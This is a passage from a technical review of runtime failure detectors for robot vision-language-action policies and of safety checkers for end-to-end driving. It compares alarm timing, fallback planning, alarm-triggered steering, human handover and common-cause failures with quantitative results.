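Late alarms explain some of the rest. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, moving the onsets two seconds later raised STAC's area from 36.4 to 53.2, ActProbe's from about 27 to 37, and VLA-TuG's from 47.9 to 55.4. STAC evidently detects many of these failures just after they begin. On LIBERO-X, however, the same change raised the areas of STAC, ActProbe and FailureSpot by at most about five points.

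The kinds of failure probably matter more in LIBERO-X. In 37 per cent of the failed LIBERO-X runs, the robot went for the wrong object, and in another 12 per cent it took the right object to the wrong place. An arm can make either mistake with smooth, consistent movements that an action-based detector classifies as normal. None of the π0.5 failures in LIBERO-10 involved the wrong object.

The training data differ as well. LIBERO-X has ten runs for each of its 218 tasks, and only 65 per cent of the runs from seen tasks went into training. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on 50 runs per task, and it improved further with up to 200. FailureSpot has no public code, so Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and may have missed important details. They also tested it on different policies from those in its original evaluation.

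ActProbe, SAFE and FailureSpot have all scored lower in other researchers' tests than in their developers' tests. When Ma and colleagues tested SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks, its run-level ROC-AUC was 67.7 per cent with π0 and 54.5 per cent with OpenVLA, against an average of 78 per cent in its developers' evaluation. Ma and colleagues trained it on three tasks, while the developers used seven for LIBERO-10. In the VLA-Scope comparison, ActProbe and SAFE-MLP scored almost the same after 60 actions. A difference of a few points between detectors from separate papers is therefore no reason to choose one over the other.

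The low areas show that a detector can predict well whether a run will end in failure and still give very little early warning. They do not refute the earlier results, which measured that easier kind of prediction. For an engineer who needs time to intervene, the comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues is more relevant, though it may underrate action-based detectors where robots fail through hesitation or jerky movements.

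### An early alarm may only mean a hard task

A detector can also score very well on the early-detection measure by identifying only which task it is monitoring, without recognising any sign of trouble. If two tasks are equally common, and one fails 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, such a detector flags 90 per cent of failures before their onset at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Its early-detection area is 80, higher than VLA-TuG's in any of the tests.

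VLA-TuG's training labels may encourage this shortcut because they assign a high score from the first step of a failed run. Podolinsky and colleagues also trained a version that treats only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset as failure and everything earlier as normal. Its area was about 20 points lower than the full version's on the seen tasks of LIBERO-X, so much of the full version's early detection there seems to depend on information available well before the mistake. The identity of the task is an obvious candidate. The two versions were almost equal on new tasks, as expected if the full version relied on task identity. But the full version led by 13.5 points on new skills, so it must also have learned something that transfers.

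Comparing only runs of the same task prevents a detector from using differences between tasks as a shortcut. In this comparison, the detector by Jadhav and colleagues ranked just 62 per cent of pairs of runs correctly.

A forecast based on a task's difficulty can still be useful. An operator might assign a person to watch every run of a task that fails nine times in ten. But the operator could get the same information from the task's past success rate, without a detector, and could not use it to decide when to stop the robot or to predict which runs will succeed.

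### Alarms close to the onset

MIND, a monitor by Ahmed and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to VLA-TuG and is trained on failed runs using only the data after the onset. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a VLA's internal features as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Many of these sparse features correspond to something a person can name, such as "the gripper is about to close". MIND keeps a name only if it is correct at least 90 per cent of the time the feature is active. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is active now, how often it has been active over three time windows and how often it switches on and off. A linear or tree-based classifier turns these records into a failure score, and the alarm requires three high scores in a row.

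In simulation with π0.5, MIND detected 99 per cent of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the onset. The same kind of monitor applied to the original internal features took 25 steps, and a rule that raises an alarm when a run lasts unusually long took 158. With OpenVLA, MIND's median delay was 17 to 28 steps, depending on the task set.

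In the OpenVLA tests, 7 to 21 per cent of the alarms from one version of MIND came before the onset. For the monitor on the original features, the share was 29 to 38 per cent on two of the three sets of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues do not count this higher share in the second monitor's favour, because they interpret such alarms as responses to early differences between runs that are unrelated to the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues would count the same alarms as successful early detections. The share alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right; that would require checking whether the early scores still separate failed from successful runs of the same task with the same starting conditions.

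On a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of MIND detected 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in eight successful runs. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, which is a different reference point from the one used for the 10-step delay. The operator typically stopped the arm about two seconds after the attempt had gone wrong, so the alarm probably came close to the onset of failure here too. The result is fragile, because the main version of the monitor did not do reliably better than chance on the real arm.

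### Failures with and without warning signs

Some failures cannot be predicted, and a detector can at best react to them quickly. In the surgical tests of FoMo-FD, Huang and colleagues forced the gripper open to make it drop a ring, moved a needle within the gripper, and froze the camera image. They chose when to do this, so no earlier image or action could have revealed that a failure was coming. Outside the laboratory, a person bumping the table has the same effect.

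Other failures develop over several seconds. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 often repeats an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST tends to swing the arm widely, and OpenVLA tends to stop moving. A detector can raise an alarm while the robot still has time to finish the task, but whether that alarm is early depends on which moment is labeled as the start of the failure. An alarm after the second missed grasp is late if the label marks the first miss, but early if it marks the moment when an operator would lose patience.

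Between these extremes are mistakes that begin with a bad decision. When an arm heads for the wrong object, the error is visible before it touches anything, and a gripper's misalignment may be visible before it closes. However, grasp failures, which made up 57 per cent of the failures on Podolinsky and colleagues' real arm, began 4.7 seconds into the run on average, so even an alarm at the first image would typically have given less than five seconds' notice.

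| Detector and test | Reference point | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|
| MIND, simulation, π0.5 | Simulator rule | Median of 10 steps after |
| MIND, simulation, OpenVLA | Simulator rule | Median of 17 to 28 steps after |
| MIND, real arm, stove task | Operator's stop | Median of 2 seconds before |
| FoMo-FD, surgical tasks, wrist camera | Failure onset | Average of 0.98 seconds after |
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-X, unseen tasks | Onset marked by Gemini | At or before in 35% of failures |

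LIBERO runs at 20 control steps per second, so if MIND's steps are control steps, its delays in simulation are between 0.5 and 1.4 seconds. FoMo-FD's average includes only alarms at or after the onset.

VLA-TuG's result shows that some alarms come before the onset of failure, but not how long before, because an alarm one step before the onset counts the same as one ten seconds before. Podolinsky and colleagues only moved the onsets later, which makes the test easier. Moving them one or two seconds earlier would show how many alarms leave that much time to act. Until someone reports such a test, the measurements support the claim that alarms come within about a second and a half of the onset for many failures, and before the onset, by an unknown margin, for about a third of failures on new simulated tasks.

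## From alarm to intervention

An alarm helps only if it arrives while some response can still succeed. This deadline may fall before or after the failure onset. A car must start braking well before a collision, but a robot arm that misses a cup can try again as long as the cup is still standing.

### The time budget

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and starts to brake 0.5 seconds after an alarm. It covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres. At constant speed it would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds. The alarm must therefore come at least 1.5 seconds before the collision expected at constant speed. For speed $v$, maximum braking $a$ and reaction time $t_r$, the minimum warning is

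$$t_{\text{warn}} = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s, the same car needs 2.5 seconds.

The reaction time includes every delay between the first sign of trouble and the response. In the LIBERO-X tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the policy executes eight actions per query at 20 actions per second, so the detector receives new features only every 0.4 seconds. If a sign appears just after one query, the detector can't pick it up until the next, and the car could travel another 4 metres in that time. Smoothing a score to avoid false alarms also takes time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes runs on real robots in which a smoothed score raised the alarm late because it crossed the threshold only after successive action chunks had persistently contradicted each other.

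Many of the measured alarms come within about a second and a half after the failure begins. That is soon enough to retry a missed grasp, but too late to prevent a collision.

### What each response requires

| Response | What must be true when the alarm comes |
|---|---|
| Stop | The robot can stop in time, and it is safe at rest |
| Switch to a fallback controller | The controller can recover from the current state, and its sensors still work |
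| Retry or resample actions | The objects are still within reach and intact, and the policy sometimes samples a good action |
| Steer the policy | The policy has the necessary skill, and the correction brings it out |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available, and the robot stays safe until they take control |

Lee and colleagues met the condition for a fallback controller by trying uncertainty thresholds until they found one that left their MPC expert time to recover. The fallback can also be another learned policy. In *AEGIS* (2026), which is unrelated to the barrier filter of the same name, a small VLA controls the robot by default while a detector monitors its internal features. After an alarm, a stronger policy takes over at the next chunk boundary and keeps control only while the alarm lasts. A cap limits how much of each run the stronger policy may handle. Limiting its use saves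 computation, but the stronger policy has no guarantee either, and it must continue from wherever the weaker one left the robot.

Resampling often fails because all the samples come from the same policy. If π0 has misidentified the target, all forty samples may reach for the wrong object.

### Keeping a fallback available before the alarm

A planner can ensure in advance that a safe response to an alarm will be available. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticised earlier monitoring systems for assuming that their fallback was safe, for example that a person could always take over. They give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails, which is a poor fallback if the drone is above a busy road.

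In their system, a neural network estimates the full state $\hat x$ from camera images, and simpler sensors provide a partial measurement $y$, such as speed, that stays accurate if the network fails. A *recovery set* $X_R$ contains states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe forever using only $y$. For the drone, this could be all states in which it has landed away from the road.

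At every step, MPC computes a nominal plan and a fallback plan $u^F$ together. Let $\mathcal R_k$ be the set of all states that the robot could occupy after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given bounded disturbances and a bounded error in $\hat x$. The optimisation requires

$$\mathcal R_k \subseteq X \ \text{ for } k=0,\dots,T, \qquad \mathcal R_{T+1} \subseteq X_R, \qquad u_0 = u^F_0 .$$

The first two conditions keep the robot within its constraints $X$ until it reaches the recovery set. The third makes both plans start with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the robot has already executed the first action of a valid fallback plan and can continue with the rest, without relying on the new image.

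This means the monitor only has to raise the alarm by the first step at which a perception fault occurs, rather than predict the fault. Sinha and colleagues define a perception fault as an error in $\hat x$ beyond the assumed bound. A larger bound makes normal operation more cautious, but a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on runs in which a program with access to the true state triggers the fallback at the first fault. They record the monitor's anomaly score at that moment in each run. Suppose they have 49 such scores and accept a miss probability of δ = 0.1. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds the fifth lowest of these. By the same ranking argument as for false alarms, it misses a new fault under the same conditions with probability 5/50, or 10 per cent. They prove a slightly looser bound of δ + 1/50, or 12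 per cent.

This conformal threshold bounds missed faults, whereas most of those used in failure detectors bound false alarms. If the anomaly score is poor, the robot would stay safe but would keep abandoning its task. The bound weakens if conditions change after calibration.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. Its planner first slowed the drone and kept a landing spot available on the near side. It let the drone cross only once it had found a plan that could reach the far side. Another drone, whose planner looked for a fallback only after a fault occurred, landed on the road. Both drones had a perfect monitor, so the difference came entirely from planning.

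A second experiment tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that taxied along a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could degrade the network's estimates, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, with almost no false alarms even at a risk tolerance of 5 per cent. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the aircraft that braked would otherwise have left the runway, so some of the stops were unnecessary even though the perception fault was real.

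The method does not transfer directly to an end-to-end policy, which may not produce a state estimate whose error engineers can bound. The fallback also needs known dynamics and sensors that keep working when the camera fails. The system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, which is acceptable for an aircraft in a snowstorm but not for a kitchen robot that raises several alarms an hour.

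Later work has mostly developed the two halves separately. RAIL and PACS verify a stopping manoeuvre before each motion, but they have no detector for task failures. Recent systems for VLAs use calibrated alarms to change the policy's behaviour but do not reserve a recovery plan. Besides monitoring, Agia's dissertation addresses reliability by tracing failures to influential training demonstrations and by planning sequences of skills that are likely to succeed together.

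### Does alarm-triggered steering raise success?

*Steering* changes what a policy does during a run without retraining it. Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, measured whether it works better when an alarm triggers it. They trained a small second policy by reinforcement learning on recorded data, with the VLA's internal features as its input. When the SAFE detector raises an alarm, the system generates actions by mixing the two policies' velocity fields,

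$$v = w\,v_{\text{VLA}} + (1-w)\,v_{\text{RL}},$$

with a different random weight $w$, averaging 0.5, for each candidate. A separate model called a verifier then scores the candidates, and the robot executes the best one. Without an alarm, all the candidates come from the VLA alone.

The table gives success rates in simulation. The baseline runs, without steering, also used several candidates, reworded instructions and the verifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of the second policy. Tan and colleagues report the improvement over this baseline, and the first two figures in the baseline column were calculated by subtracting that improvement. In the fourth column, the verifier's scores rather than SAFE trigger the steering.

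| Policy and test | No steering | Constant steering | Verifier's alarm | SAFE's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, unfamiliar instructions | 50.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| π0, unfamiliar scenes | 45.3% | 46.5% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5, unfamiliar instructions | 31.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% | 42.7% |

In the last two rows, constant steering added only one or two points, and most of the improvement came from steering only after an alarm. The same pattern appeared on a real arm, with 30 runs of each of four tasks. Steering after an alarm raised the success rate by 17.5 points over no steering and 14.2 points over constant steering. In one task, the arm had to put a roll of tape into a toolbox. π0 grasped the tape accurately but often hit the side of the box. Constant steering spoiled the grasp, while steering after an alarm did not interfere with it and then lifted the tape higher.

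This is good evidence that constant steering does harm, but weaker evidence that the detector finds the right moments to steer. The verifier's scores separated successful from failed runs poorly, yet using them to trigger steering gave about two thirds of SAFE's advantage over constant steering with π0.5. Some of the benefit may come simply from steering less often. Tan and colleagues did not test a trigger that fired equally often but at random, which would show how much.

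They also tuned the alarm threshold separately for each task. They ranked candidate thresholds by the detector's accuracy, tried the best three in more runs, and kept the one with the highest task success. An engineer would have to repeat this for each new task. The detector trained in simulation did not work on the real arm, so they had to collect real runs to train another.

Computation time also limits this response. Sampling 32 candidates from π0 and scoring them took more than 0.8 seconds, almost all of it spent running π0 and the verifier. That delay is acceptable when the robot is handling a stationary object such as a roll of tape.

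Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate another kind of steering with VLA-TuG. In one simulated run, the alarm paused the policy as the arm was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. A hand-written rule moved the gripper towards the correct compartment, and the policy then finished the task. They claim in the abstract that such steering improves success, but they show only individual examples and list the lack of an evaluation among the paper's limitations.

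### When intervening does more harm than good

The effect of an intervention on success depends on how many failures it rescues and how many successes it spoils. If π is the share of runs that would fail, $r$ the share of flagged failures that the response rescues, and $h$ the share of falsely flagged successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

$$\pi \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot r \;-\; (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR} \cdot h .$$

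Whether intervention helps depends on how often the policy would otherwise fail. The earlier detector flags 80 per cent of failures and 10 per cent of successes, and we assume that the response rescues half of the flagged failures. If half of all runs would fail, intervention raises the success rate even if it ruins every flagged success. If only 5 per cent would fail, it lowers the success rate once it ruins more than about 21 per cent of the flagged successes. The policies that Tan and colleagues steered failed in about half of their runs or more, so a policy that rarely fails is unlikely to see similar gains.

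Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) try to limit this harm directly in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*. Their system, LFP, steers a VLA by rewriting its instruction during the run. Some rewordings make the policy worse, so a second model predicts from the first image and the original instruction whether steering will help. Jeong and colleagues set that model's threshold by conformal prediction on cases where steering had lowered success. If new cases resemble these, LFP steers in at most a chosen share of the cases where steering would do harm.

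In simulation, the calibrated rule steered in 9.3 per cent of cases where steering was harmful, against a target of 10 per cent. The uncalibrated rule, which steered whenever the predicted benefit was not negative, did so in 38.9 per cent. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the success rate was 70.9 per cent with constant steering, 75.0 per cent with the uncalibrated rule and 76.0 per cent with the calibrated rule. Most of the gain came from allowing the system not to steer. Calibration added only one percentage point, partly because it also made the system withhold some helpful steering.

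LFP makes this decision once, before the robot moves, so it does not test whether an alarm during the run comes in time. Its rewritten instructions can still help the robot respond to events. In one demonstration, a person took a green cube back out of the basket where the robot had put it. With the original instruction, the VLA then put the cube in the wrong basket. With a new instruction from LFP that named the correct basket, the robot recovered.

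### Asking a person for help

Requests for human help began largely as a way to collect training data. SafeDAgger, a 2016 extension of DAgger, trained a classifier to predict when the policy's action would differ too much from the expert's, and gave the expert control in those cases. ThriftyDAgger later set its thresholds to fit a budget of human interventions. Both methods used the expert's corrections as demonstrations for the next round of training, so a request for help could be useful even if the policy would have succeeded alone.

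During deployment, the person's reaction time counts against the time budget. If a driver needs 2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, the car in the example needs 30 metres, and the alarm must come 3 seconds before the expected collision. A remote operator may also be busy with another robot. The robot therefore needs a safe way to wait until the person takes over, which for a robot arm usually means stopping first. Calling an operator does not solve the problem when stopping is itself dangerous.

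False alarms use up the operator's time. In the earlier example, 95 of the 135 alarms in 1,000 runs were false. If each alarm takes two minutes to resolve, the operator spends 270 minutes on alarms, including 190 on runs that would have succeeded anyway. People who receive mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them.

Sending only some alarms to a person would reduce this load. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the failure types that VLA-TuG predicts to choose between stopping, retrying and handing over, based on the riskiest of the three most likely types. The predictions are not yet reliable enough for unfamiliar tasks. On new tasks with the real arm, the type predicted as most likely was correct only 8 per cent more often, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common type.

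## Safeguards around end-to-end driving

A robot arm that stops after an alarm usually leaves the people around it time to react, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Braking is still right when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, so a safeguard for driving must determine when to brake, when to steer around an obstacle and when to carry on.

Other drivers also react to what the car does. Suppose the car is about to change lanes 20 metres ahead of another car that is travelling 5 m/s faster. If the safeguard assumes that the other driver keeps a constant speed, it predicts a collision after 4 seconds and rejects the manoeuvre. If the other driver brakes gently at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 12.5 metres and the cars don't collide. The car may never merge into dense traffic if its safeguard always assumes the worst case, but assuming that other drivers will yield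 will sometimes be wrong.

The safeguard needs the positions of other cars, so engineers have to give it its own perception system or reuse part of the driving network's.

### SafetyNet: rules that check a learned plan

In a common design, the network proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds and fixed rules test it. If the trajectory fails, a fallback replaces it. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from Toyota's Woven Planet, tested such a checker in San Francisco. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving. The planner is not strictly end-to-end, because it receives a map and the perception system's list of road users instead of raw images.

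The rules reject trajectories that exceed the car's limits on acceleration, jerk or steering, leave the drivable surface, run a red light or stop sign, or violate another driver's right of way. They also compare the trajectory with the predicted positions of other road users, using measures such as the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, and the *time headway*, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed. A car driving at 15 m/s, 12 metres behind another at 14 m/s, has a comfortable time to collision of 12 seconds but a headway of only 0.8 seconds, which leaves little time to react if the car in front brakes hard.

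If the network's trajectory $\bar\tau$ fails a test, the fallback layer generates candidates that follow the lane at a steady speed, keep a set distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that break the rules and executes the one closest to the network's proposal:

$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i}\ \lVert \bar\tau - \tau^i \rVert_2 .$$

The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles. Passiveness means the car drove much more slowly than the human in the recording and fell behind.

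| Event | Planner alone | Planner with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback layer prevented 95 per cent of collisions but made the car more passive. It kept collisions low even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. The planner often cut corners or treated a bus as if it were the size of a car, and simple geometric rules catch both mistakes.

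These figures are the company's own, and the simulation treated recorded perception output as the true state of the world. If the perception system missed a cyclist during recording, the simulation contained no cyclist for the car to hit. The results therefore measure how well the rules catch planning errors when perception is correct.

On the road, the system drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the time. That distance is too short to confirm the collision rate, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile test would have an even chance of no collisions.

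The fallback layer can also be left with no good trajectory to choose from. In one simulated run, it accepted a trajectory close to the lane boundary before an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. No fallback trajectory could then restore a comfortable distance. A predictive safety filter might have rejected the first trajectory, but only if its assumptions about the oncoming vehicle were right.

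A vehicle can follow all such rules and still be unable to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* showed this in 108 runs of a simplified highway simulator with deliberately faulty route commands. A Simplex-style check of immediate driving safety detected none of the commands that made the mission impossible, and the success rate stayed at 44 per cent. A monitor that also made predictions about checkpoints, restricted zones and remaining fuel raised the rate to 73 per cent.

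### Argus: taking over and driving around the obstacle

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard to three end-to-end drivers, TCP, UniAD and VAD. A separate network turns the car's camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. ARGUS then predicts the motion of all vehicles for the next 3 seconds, assuming that each keeps its current acceleration and steering angle. To allow for growing error, it gradually enlarges the predicted vehicles, up to twice their size for other cars. It issues a warning when the predicted moment of collision has not moved further into the future since the previous check.

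In the setting chosen for UniAD, Argus takes over when four of the last five checks produced warnings. It also takes over if the car violates a stop signal or stands still for too long without reason. It returns control after 20 checks without a hazard.

During a takeover, a search algorithm plans a path around stationary obstacles, and the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula for following another vehicle, sets the acceleration:

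$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle or obstacle ahead, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $s^*$ the desired gap. The car slows as $s$ shrinks towards $s^*$. Argus applies the formula to everything the car might hit, including a virtual obstacle at each red light, and uses the lowest resulting speed.

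The table gives results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. "True scene" means that Argus received the positions of all objects directly from the simulator.

| Driver | Success: alone | Success: Argus | Success: Argus, true scene | Collisions per km: alone | Collisions per km: Argus | Collisions per km: Argus, true scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
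| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved collisions and more than doubled the success rate. The car also got stuck about 75 per cent less often, because Argus can drive around an obstacle instead of only braking. Unlike SafetyNet, Argus improved safety without making the car more passive.

Wang and colleagues report that Argus improved the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, by an average of 150 per cent. This figure is less informative because it averages a 54 per cent gain on Bench2Drive with a 247 per cent gain on 20 long routes, where the scores were close to zero. On those routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.5 to 2.1 out of 100, and no driver completed a route successfully with or without Argus.

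Wang and colleagues also claim a formal guarantee that the car is safe, or becomes safe one frame after a necessary takeover, if perception and the model of the dynamics are accurate. This is hard to accept, since about four collisions per kilometre remained even with the true scene (last column of the table). Argus waits for repeated warnings, so a crash may already be unavoidable when it takes over. Its driver model also uses a braking parameter $b$ of 20 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road. With this value, the desired gap is 9.9 metres when a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. With $b$ = 5 m/s², it would be 13.2 metres, and the car would brake earlier.

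### AutoAgent0: fewer collisions or more completed routes

*AutoAgent0* (2026) separates the effect of rejecting bad plans from the effect of finding better ones. Its checker gives each trajectory a score,

$$\text{score} = C \cdot D \cdot P \cdot \frac{5\,T + 5\,E + 2\,L}{12},$$

and rejects it if the score is below 0.43. $C$ is 0 if the checker predicts a collision, and $D$ is 0 if the trajectory ends off the road. $T$ is 0 if the trajectory fails a separate time-to-collision test, and $P$ is 0 if it fails that test because of a pedestrian. $E$ measures progress and $L$ is 0 if the trajectory ends too far from the centre of a lane. The other values are at most 1.

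A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test because of another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, if it makes full progress and stays in its lane. The checker may then accept it, but it always rejects a trajectory that fails the test because of a pedestrian.

If every proposed trajectory fails, a vision-language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, or reversing and then passing on the left. A program tries different distances and speeds for that manoeuvre, and the checker tests the results. If all of them fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. If no acceptable manoeuvre is found, the car brakes.

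The table shows what each part contributed on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that includes rare situations. The driver was SparseDriveV2, a camera-based end-to-end network.

| Configuration | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object detections as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
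| Complete system, true scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because many cars now stopped and never finished. Recovery manoeuvres got them moving again but nearly tripled collisions from their lowest level. An engineer who cares mainly about collisions might therefore prefer the system without recovery, despite its lower success rate.

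How well the system chooses a manoeuvre matters more than whether it has several to choose from. When it chose at random, success fell to 73 per cent and collisions rose to 0.210 per route, both worse than with braking.

The complete system also raised UniAD's success rate from 32.0 to 69.0 per cent and BridgeDrive's, the highest of the drivers tested, from 85.0 to 90.3 per cent. Part of the improvement probably comes from better perception, because the object detector comes from BridgeDrive and uses lidar, which UniAD and SparseDriveV2 lack. SparseDriveV2 with the full safeguard still did slightly worse than BridgeDrive alone.

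Other safeguards lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate on 160 routes. Without a safeguard, the rate was 63.8 per cent. It fell to 55.6 per cent with RSS (responsibility-sensitive safety), a set of safe-distance rules that trigger braking, and to 48.8 per cent with a model predictive controller (MPC) that adjusted only the speed. However, these safeguards could replace SparseDriveV2's trajectory only if the replacement had a higher score. In one run with animals on the road, the RSS rules required braking, but the original trajectory scored higher, so the car drove on and later hit them. RSS braking is meant to be mandatory, so this was not a fair test of the rules.

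The recovery results also depend on a simulator that pauses while the vision-language model answers. A typical request to Opus 5 took 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel 47 metres. The delay matters much less if the car is already stopped behind an obstacle. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that a real car would need a separate low-level safety controller during the wait.

### BarrierNet: a filter inside the driving network

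A control barrier function can also form the last layer of the driving network. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2022) uses this design, called BarrierNet, to keep a car in its lane and away from obstacles. From one camera image, the network estimates the car's position in the lane, its heading error and the obstacle's position. It also proposes an acceleration and a steering rate, which a quadratic program then corrects.

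For an obstacle, the barrier function is

$$b = \Delta s^2 + (d-d_{\text{obs}})^2 - r^2,$$

where $\Delta s$ is the distance to the obstacle along the road, $d$ and $d_{\text{obs}}$ are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle, and $r$ is the radius of a disc that covers the obstacle. Acceleration and steering rate affect the position only indirectly, through speed and steering angle, so they do not appear in $\dot b$. The layer therefore applies the barrier condition in two stages. In its simplest form,

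$$\psi = \dot b + p_1 b, \qquad \dot\psi + p_2\,\psi \ge 0 .$$

If ψ starts non-negative, the second condition keeps it non-negative, and ψ ≥ 0 is the ordinary barrier condition with $p_1$ in place of γ. In BarrierNet, the network outputs $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the filter's strictness can vary from scene to scene. Training passes gradients through the quadratic program, as it does through the optimiser in MPC-based lane keeping.

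In a simulator built from real driving images, the obstacle barrier reduced the crash rate from 53 per cent to 28 per cent, and to 3 per cent when it received the true positions. Most of the remaining crashes therefore came from wrong estimates of the scene. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were especially harmful, because a filter that places a parked car on the wrong side of the lane can steer towards it.

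The baseline crash rate differs widely between tests. *ABNet* (2024) evaluated a later variant in the same simulator, where an end-to-end network without a barrier layer crashed in only 6 per cent of runs.

Xiao and colleagues also drove a full-size car on a snowy test track. Most obstacles were virtual and added to the camera image, but a few tests used a real parked car. In one example, the barrier steered the car around an obstacle it would have hit under the network's own commands. In others, it kept the car on the road in sharp turns. These runs show that the layer works on a real vehicle, but they are individual examples and do not give a crash rate.

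### Warning before a driving failure

A monitor can also try to predict failure directly from the camera images. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from the same kind of images as the driving network, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the current image is out of distribution and the driving network may be unreliable (*MarMot*, 2023).

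In simulation, SelfOracle detected signs of trouble up to about 6 seconds before the car misbehaved, which would be enough time for a car at 20 m/s to stop. However, the experimenters had made the disturbances on the tracks grow gradually, and they caution that this may explain part of the early warning. Sudden hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, don't build up this way.

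Like other novelty scores, reconstruction error can also miss failures on images that look ordinary. SafetyNet's planner misjudged the size of buses, but a bus in ordinary traffic may not make an image unusual.

Uncertainty in a current driving model's output has not been a dependable warning either. In the AutoAgent0 experiments, a monitor slowed the car when SparseDriveV2 gave similar scores to many candidate trajectories, and the success rate fell from 63.8 to 46.3 per cent. In one run, the monitor registered uncertainty but not in the three consecutive updates needed to slow the car, and the car hit a pedestrian.

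Argus predicts failures by checking the planned trajectory against the scene. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within 3 seconds before a violation. By this measure, Argus caught 94 per cent of violations, and 64 per cent of its takeovers were necessary. These figures don't show how early within those 3 seconds Argus took over, because a takeover a tenth of a second before a crash also counts. The definition is also hard to apply to a takeover that prevents the violation, since that run has no violation to count back from.

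Waiting for more evidence can make a safeguard less effective. In a test with UniAD on ten routes, Wang and colleagues compared the rule of four warnings in five checks with a rule of eight in ten. The stricter rule halved the share of violations caught and reduced the success rate from 60 to 20 per cent. On a real car, even the faster rule could be slow. One check took about 365 milliseconds on the test computer, mostly to interpret the camera images, so four would take about 1.5 seconds, which equals the warning time the braking car needed at 10 m/s.

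### When the checker misses the same object

Suppose the driving network overlooks one pedestrian in 100. If a checker overlooks one in 100 independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If the checker uses the network's own detections, both miss that pedestrian once in 100, and the checker adds no protection against this error. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{driver misses}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{driver misses}).$$

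Two separate networks can fall anywhere between these cases. If darkness causes many of the driver's errors, the checker might also miss 30 per cent of the pedestrians that the driver misses. Both would then miss about one in 330, 30 times the rate under independence. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way *common-cause failures*.

| Safeguard | Source of the checker's scene |
|---|---|
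| SafetyNet | The same perception output that the planner receives |
| BarrierNet | Estimates by the driving network itself |
| Argus | A separate network that uses the car's cameras |
| AutoAgent0 | A separate detector that uses cameras and lidar |

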